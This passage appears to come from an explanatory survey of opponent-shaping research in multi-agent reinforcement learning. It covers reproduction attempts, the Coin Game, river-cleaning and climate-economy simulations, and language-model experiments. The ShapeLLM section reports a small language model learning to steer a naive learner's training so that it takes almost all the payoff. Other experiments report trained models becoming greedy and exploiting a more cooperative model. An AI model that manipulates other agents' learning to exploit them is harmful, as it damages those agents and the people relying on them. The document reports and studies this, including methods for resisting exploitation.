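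- **LOQA** reproduced its published result in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its code. They left it out as well.
- **SHAPER** fell slightly short of its pass mark in the IPD, with 2.97 against 3.15, but still entered.
- **Reciprocator** worked with its released code but not with the formula in its paper.
- **COALA-PG** also had no released code. The rebuilt version could exploit naive learners but failed to reproduce cooperation in mixed groups.

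The two exclusions cast doubt on how easily others can reproduce Advantage Alignment and LOQA in the IPD, but there were too few runs to show that the original results were wrong. COALA-PG's last place is weak evidence against it because the entrant had trained only against naive learners, without the mixed groups that are supposed to produce cooperation. It had also trained in lifetimes of 20 matches of 10 rounds, a fifth as many rounds as in the tournament.

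The tournament didn't include SOS, COLA or CGD, so it doesn't show whether more stable or more consistent updates help against unfamiliar opponents. COLA would have been hard to include fairly, because its predictions are correct only if the opponent uses the matching update.

### The Coin Game

In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to use fitted models of each other instead. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, and the other player loses 2 points if the coin was the other player's colour. If a share p of the coins goes to the player of the same colour, the pair gains an average of 2p − 1 points per coin. This is 0.6 at 80 per cent, 0.2 at 60 per cent, and zero if players ignore colour. By this measure, the agents lost two thirds of their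 gains from cooperation when they had to model each other.

In the tournament, SHAPER averaged 0.33 points per step in the Coin Game, M-FOS 0.19 and DUOS 0.05, while the naive learner and Reciprocator lost points. SHAPER scored largely at its opponents' expense. For example, it earned 0.53 per step against the naive learner, which lost 0.75.

DUOS learned like a naive learner in the Coin Game, so its result there isn't evidence of shaping. The game has too many situations for a separate change in each, so Lee and colleagues gave DUOS a simpler rule that could only shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step. After training, the rule left the step practically unchanged. DUOS still had the best self-play score of the entrants, but that score was only 0.014 per step, about what two players who ignore colour would earn.

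### Cleaning a river

CleanUp-lite is a two-player version of a game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Agents have to divide their time between cleaning a polluted river and picking apples, so cooperation takes long sequences of moves. They can also "zap" each other, which freezes the target for a while.

Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG agents in groups that included naive agents, as in the IPD. When two COALA-PG agents met, they earned more than pairs trained with the M-FOS gradient or an ordinary policy gradient. They also shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less, even less than when COALA-PG agents trained and played only with naive agents. The pattern held over five runs and matches the IPD results, where COALA-PG agents exploited naive agents and cooperated with other learning-aware ones. But naive agents would have learned too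 slowly from scratch in this game, so the researchers had to set them up differently.

### A simulated climate economy

The test with the most agents so far uses InvestESG, a simulation in which companies and investors make decisions over 100 years. Each year, companies choose how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors choose which companies to fund. Lower risk benefits every company, but only the companies that spend the money bear the cost.

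*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to this simulation. In the original settings, naive learners behaved much the same even when investors cared almost only about companies' environmental scores, which suggests that there was no real dilemma. The researchers proved that a simplified version becomes a dilemma when spending on climate risk is moderately effective. If spending has too little effect, it isn't worthwhile for anyone, and if it has enough effect, companies spend out of self-interest. In between, each company loses by spending although the group gains. In the full simulation, they made spending 70 times as effective as in the original.

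In a simulation with five companies and three investors, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than those trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and the wealth was spread more evenly across companies. Both groups reduced the yearly chance of a damaging climate event to about 0.48, the lowest the simulation allows.

However, the result is better evidence that the Advantage Alignment agents coordinated well than that they overcame a temptation to free-ride. Free-riding would normally lead naive learners to spend too little, but the PPO agents spent more than the Advantage Alignment agents, and at the wrong times. The Advantage Alignment agents spent only when the risk was rising, and shared the cost.

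Another weakness of the comparison is that all companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one set of parameters, and all investors shared another, whereas each PPO agent had its own. The researchers used whichever arrangement worked better for each method, which is fair for comparing performance, but sharing parameters could itself make coordination easier. The comparison included no other shaping methods.

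The researchers also tested whether agents would do just as well if they all maximised the group's total payoff. PPO agents with this goal failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment did well with up to ten agents. The researchers suggest that a shared total makes the effect of each agent's own actions hard to identify.

They also propose a reason why Advantage Alignment favours cooperation early in training. Its shaping term multiplies the agent's past advantages by the others' current ones. While agents are improving, their value estimates lag behind, so their past advantages look positive on average. The shaping term then rewards whatever helps the others, much as if the agent were maximising everyone's total reward. If this is right, some of the early cooperation comes from errors in the value estimates rather than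 from influencing what others learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents that maximised the total reward directly did worse.

### Can language models shape each other?

The same question arises for language models, because a company may keep training its model on conversations with other companies' models. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Garcia Segura and colleagues presented what they describe as the first study of opponent shaping between language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, follows M-FOS and SHAPER but keeps its memory in the text the model reads.

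Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with about two billion parameters. They chose each move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". The naive learner read the rules and the result of the last round, and updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The shaper also read a running count of all earlier results. It updated its own weights only after the opponent had updated five times, and was trained to maximise its total payoff over those five updates.

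The table shows average payoffs per round after training. In this IPD, a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

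In the IPD, the shaper earned almost the maximum and its opponent almost nothing, a result that no extortionate strategy of Press and Dyson's kind could achieve. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally cut it further. The opponent could have earned ten times as much by always defecting. It hardly ever defected, so it had little chance to discover this, which may be why it didn't change.

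Garcia Segura and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The shaper did about equally well against opponents that initially cooperated 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. Giving a naive learner a count of earlier results in the current 20 rounds didn't help it in the IPD or matching pennies. The count's apparent benefit in chicken came from the players' initial behaviour. When the researchers relabelled the opponent's moves, which changed its initial behaviour, the learner with the count got the worse outcome every time.

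The same method could also help both players. In stag hunt, where each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare, nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. Hunting stag together was also best for the shaper, so it needed no unusual goal to reach this outcome.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the shaper did need a modified reward. Raising its own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 led both players to learn to cooperate, and the naive learner earned 2.86 per round. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs would have made cooperating its best choice whatever its opponent did, leaving the opponent free to defect.

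These experiments used one small model, which could neither reason at length nor talk to its opponent. They don't show whether larger models would be better at shaping or at resisting it.

### Training language models to resist exploitation

Unlike the small networks in earlier experiments, language models start out with cooperative habits from human text and later training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, asked whether these habits survive when each model learns to maximise its own payoff. They tested several open models in three games:

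- **The IPD**, with the moves renamed "A" and "B" so that the models couldn't simply recall the familiar game.
- **A splitting game**, in which two players who value items differently each claim a share.
- **Trust-and-Split**, in which each player privately receives a rock-paper-scissors hand. The hands determine how much each player values the coins, and the players exchange messages before they make their claims.

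The splitting game contains a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a hat is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and a book is worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Ben. If both claim the same item, each gets half. If each claims only their favourite, they get 10 each. If Ann claims both items while Ben claims only the book, she gets 10.5 and he gets 5. If both claim everything, they get 5.5 each. Each player does better by claiming everything, whatever the other does, but when both do so they are worse off than if each had claimed only their favourite.

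Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in all three games, even though they were cooperative at first. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which was too cooperative when it ran with little reasoning.

Piche and colleagues then trained models with Advantage Alignment. They chose it over LOLA because they considered LOLA's computing cost, which grows with the square of the number of parameters, impractical for language models. They made two main changes:

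1. Value networks are unreliable for language models, so the agent plays several games with the same random events, such as the same item values. It estimates how good its actions were by comparing its payoff in one game with its average payoff in the others.
2. The agent sometimes plays against earlier versions of itself, so that it doesn't learn a strategy that works only against its latest version.

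In all three games, the trained models earned higher total payoffs than models trained in the ordinary way. They also punished greedy opponents. When a naive learner trained against a frozen copy of one of these models, it didn't find a way to exploit the model and moved towards cooperation instead. This is the reverse of the ShapeLLM result in the IPD, where the model with foresight exploited its opponent.

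Training required access to both players' payoffs, but the trained model acts only on what it can observe. A developer could therefore train it on simulated games and then deploy it against unfamiliar players.

These results and the climate simulation come from the Montreal group that developed Advantage Alignment. Lee and colleagues, working independently, couldn't reproduce the method's behaviour in the much simpler IPD with small networks. The language-model experiments used a modified version of the method, and their code is published, so other researchers can check them directly.
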